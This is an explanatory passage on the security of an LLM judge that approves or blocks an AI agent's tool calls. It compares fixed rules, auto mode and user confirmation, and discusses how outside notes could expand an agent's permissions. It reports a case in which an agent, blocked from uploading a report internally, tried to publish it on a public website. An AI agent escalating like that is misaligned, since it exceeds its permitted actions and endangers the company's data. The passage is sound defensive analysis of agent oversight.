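Adding the judge narrows the agent's permissions if the company used to allow every call the rules left undecided, and widens them if it used to refuse every such call. The guarantee still covers the calls that the fixed rules forbid. In the example, no file labelled "confidential" can leave the company whatever the judge decides, but nothing guarantees that the contract goes to the right auditor.

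Christodorescu and colleagues hold that outside material must not be able to expand an agent's permissions on its own. A judge that reads the handover notes and makes the final decision on the email comes close to breaking this principle, because the notes can affect what the agent may do. Requiring the user to confirm after the judge approves restores a check that the notes cannot satisfy. Christodorescu and colleagues also warn that people are an unreliable check, since a user may approve a prompt without understanding it.

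In auto mode, by contrast, the judge takes over approvals that the user would otherwise have given, so more can happen without a human decision. The user normally hears only about calls that the judge has blocked, and nobody reviews the ones it wrongly accepts. Anthropic says this is an improvement for people who had switched approval prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve each action carefully. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

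A judge that reviews only permitted calls may still offer less assurance than the formula suggests. If the fixed rules allow any email to anyone, the judge cannot widen them, but they already permit every email a company would worry about. The argument also fails when a fixed rule uses the judge's answer as a condition, as with Sapien's yes-or-no questions, because a wrong "yes" can permit a call that the rule should have blocked.

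Blocking a call can also do harm, for instance by leaving a flight change half finished. An agent may respond to an obstacle by trying something worse. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public website, which the judge blocked. If the judge had caused the first failure by mistake, it would then have had to judge the second call correctly to keep the report from being published.
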